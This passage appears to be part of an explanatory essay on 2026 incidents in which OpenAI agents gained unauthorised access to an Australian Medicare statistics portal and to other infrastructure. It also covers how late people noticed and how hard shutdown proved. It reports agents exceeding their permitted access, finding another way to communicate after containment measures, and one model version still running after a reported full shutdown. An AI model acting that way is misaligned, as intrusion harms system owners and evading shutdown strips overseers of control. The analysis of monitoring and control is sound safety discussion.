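On 18 June, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had been researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

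No one in the Australian government detected the intrusion. OpenAI found it in mid-August, about eight weeks later, while reviewing old records because of the Hugging Face breach. It notified the government almost four weeks after that, on 10 September. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation first and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, and the agency told Australia's signals intelligence service four days later.

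### Late detection and successful shutdown

People noticed fastest when something stopped working. AWS engineers found the source of their outage in under an hour. At OpenAI, the June alert came while everything was running and led to no shutdown. The July alert came after a service had failed, and the company took that service offline the same day. The Medicare portal kept working, and nobody noticed the intrusion until OpenAI searched its records. These are only a few incidents, but they fit the idea that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks.

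Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to keep control of AI, can point out that OpenAI stopped its agents. It ended the tests soon after it began investigating the alert of 19 July, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the main model involved. Nothing in its account suggests that the company depended on these agents too heavily to turn them off, which is the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

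The shutdown took more than one attempt. The measures of early July worked only until 8 July, when the agents found another way to communicate. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the same family of models, but six days later they found another version still running. Stopping an agent requires an accurate list of what is running, and even OpenAI's list was incomplete. In the Medicare case, nothing was left to stop when OpenAI discovered the access, so people could only look for damage and try to prevent it from happening again.

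Neither incident is a good guide to how often ordinary operators lose control of an agent. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the Hugging Face agents' hacking abilities. By the company's own measurement, agents in such tests were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when it used ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. An administrator who uses a commercial agent to repair her servers therefore probably faces a much smaller risk of this kind.

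She also has far less help noticing it. OpenAI had monitoring tools and on-call staff, and still needed information from Hugging Face to recognise its own agents' work. If someone else's agent got into her shop's systems without breaking anything, she might only learn of it from an email.
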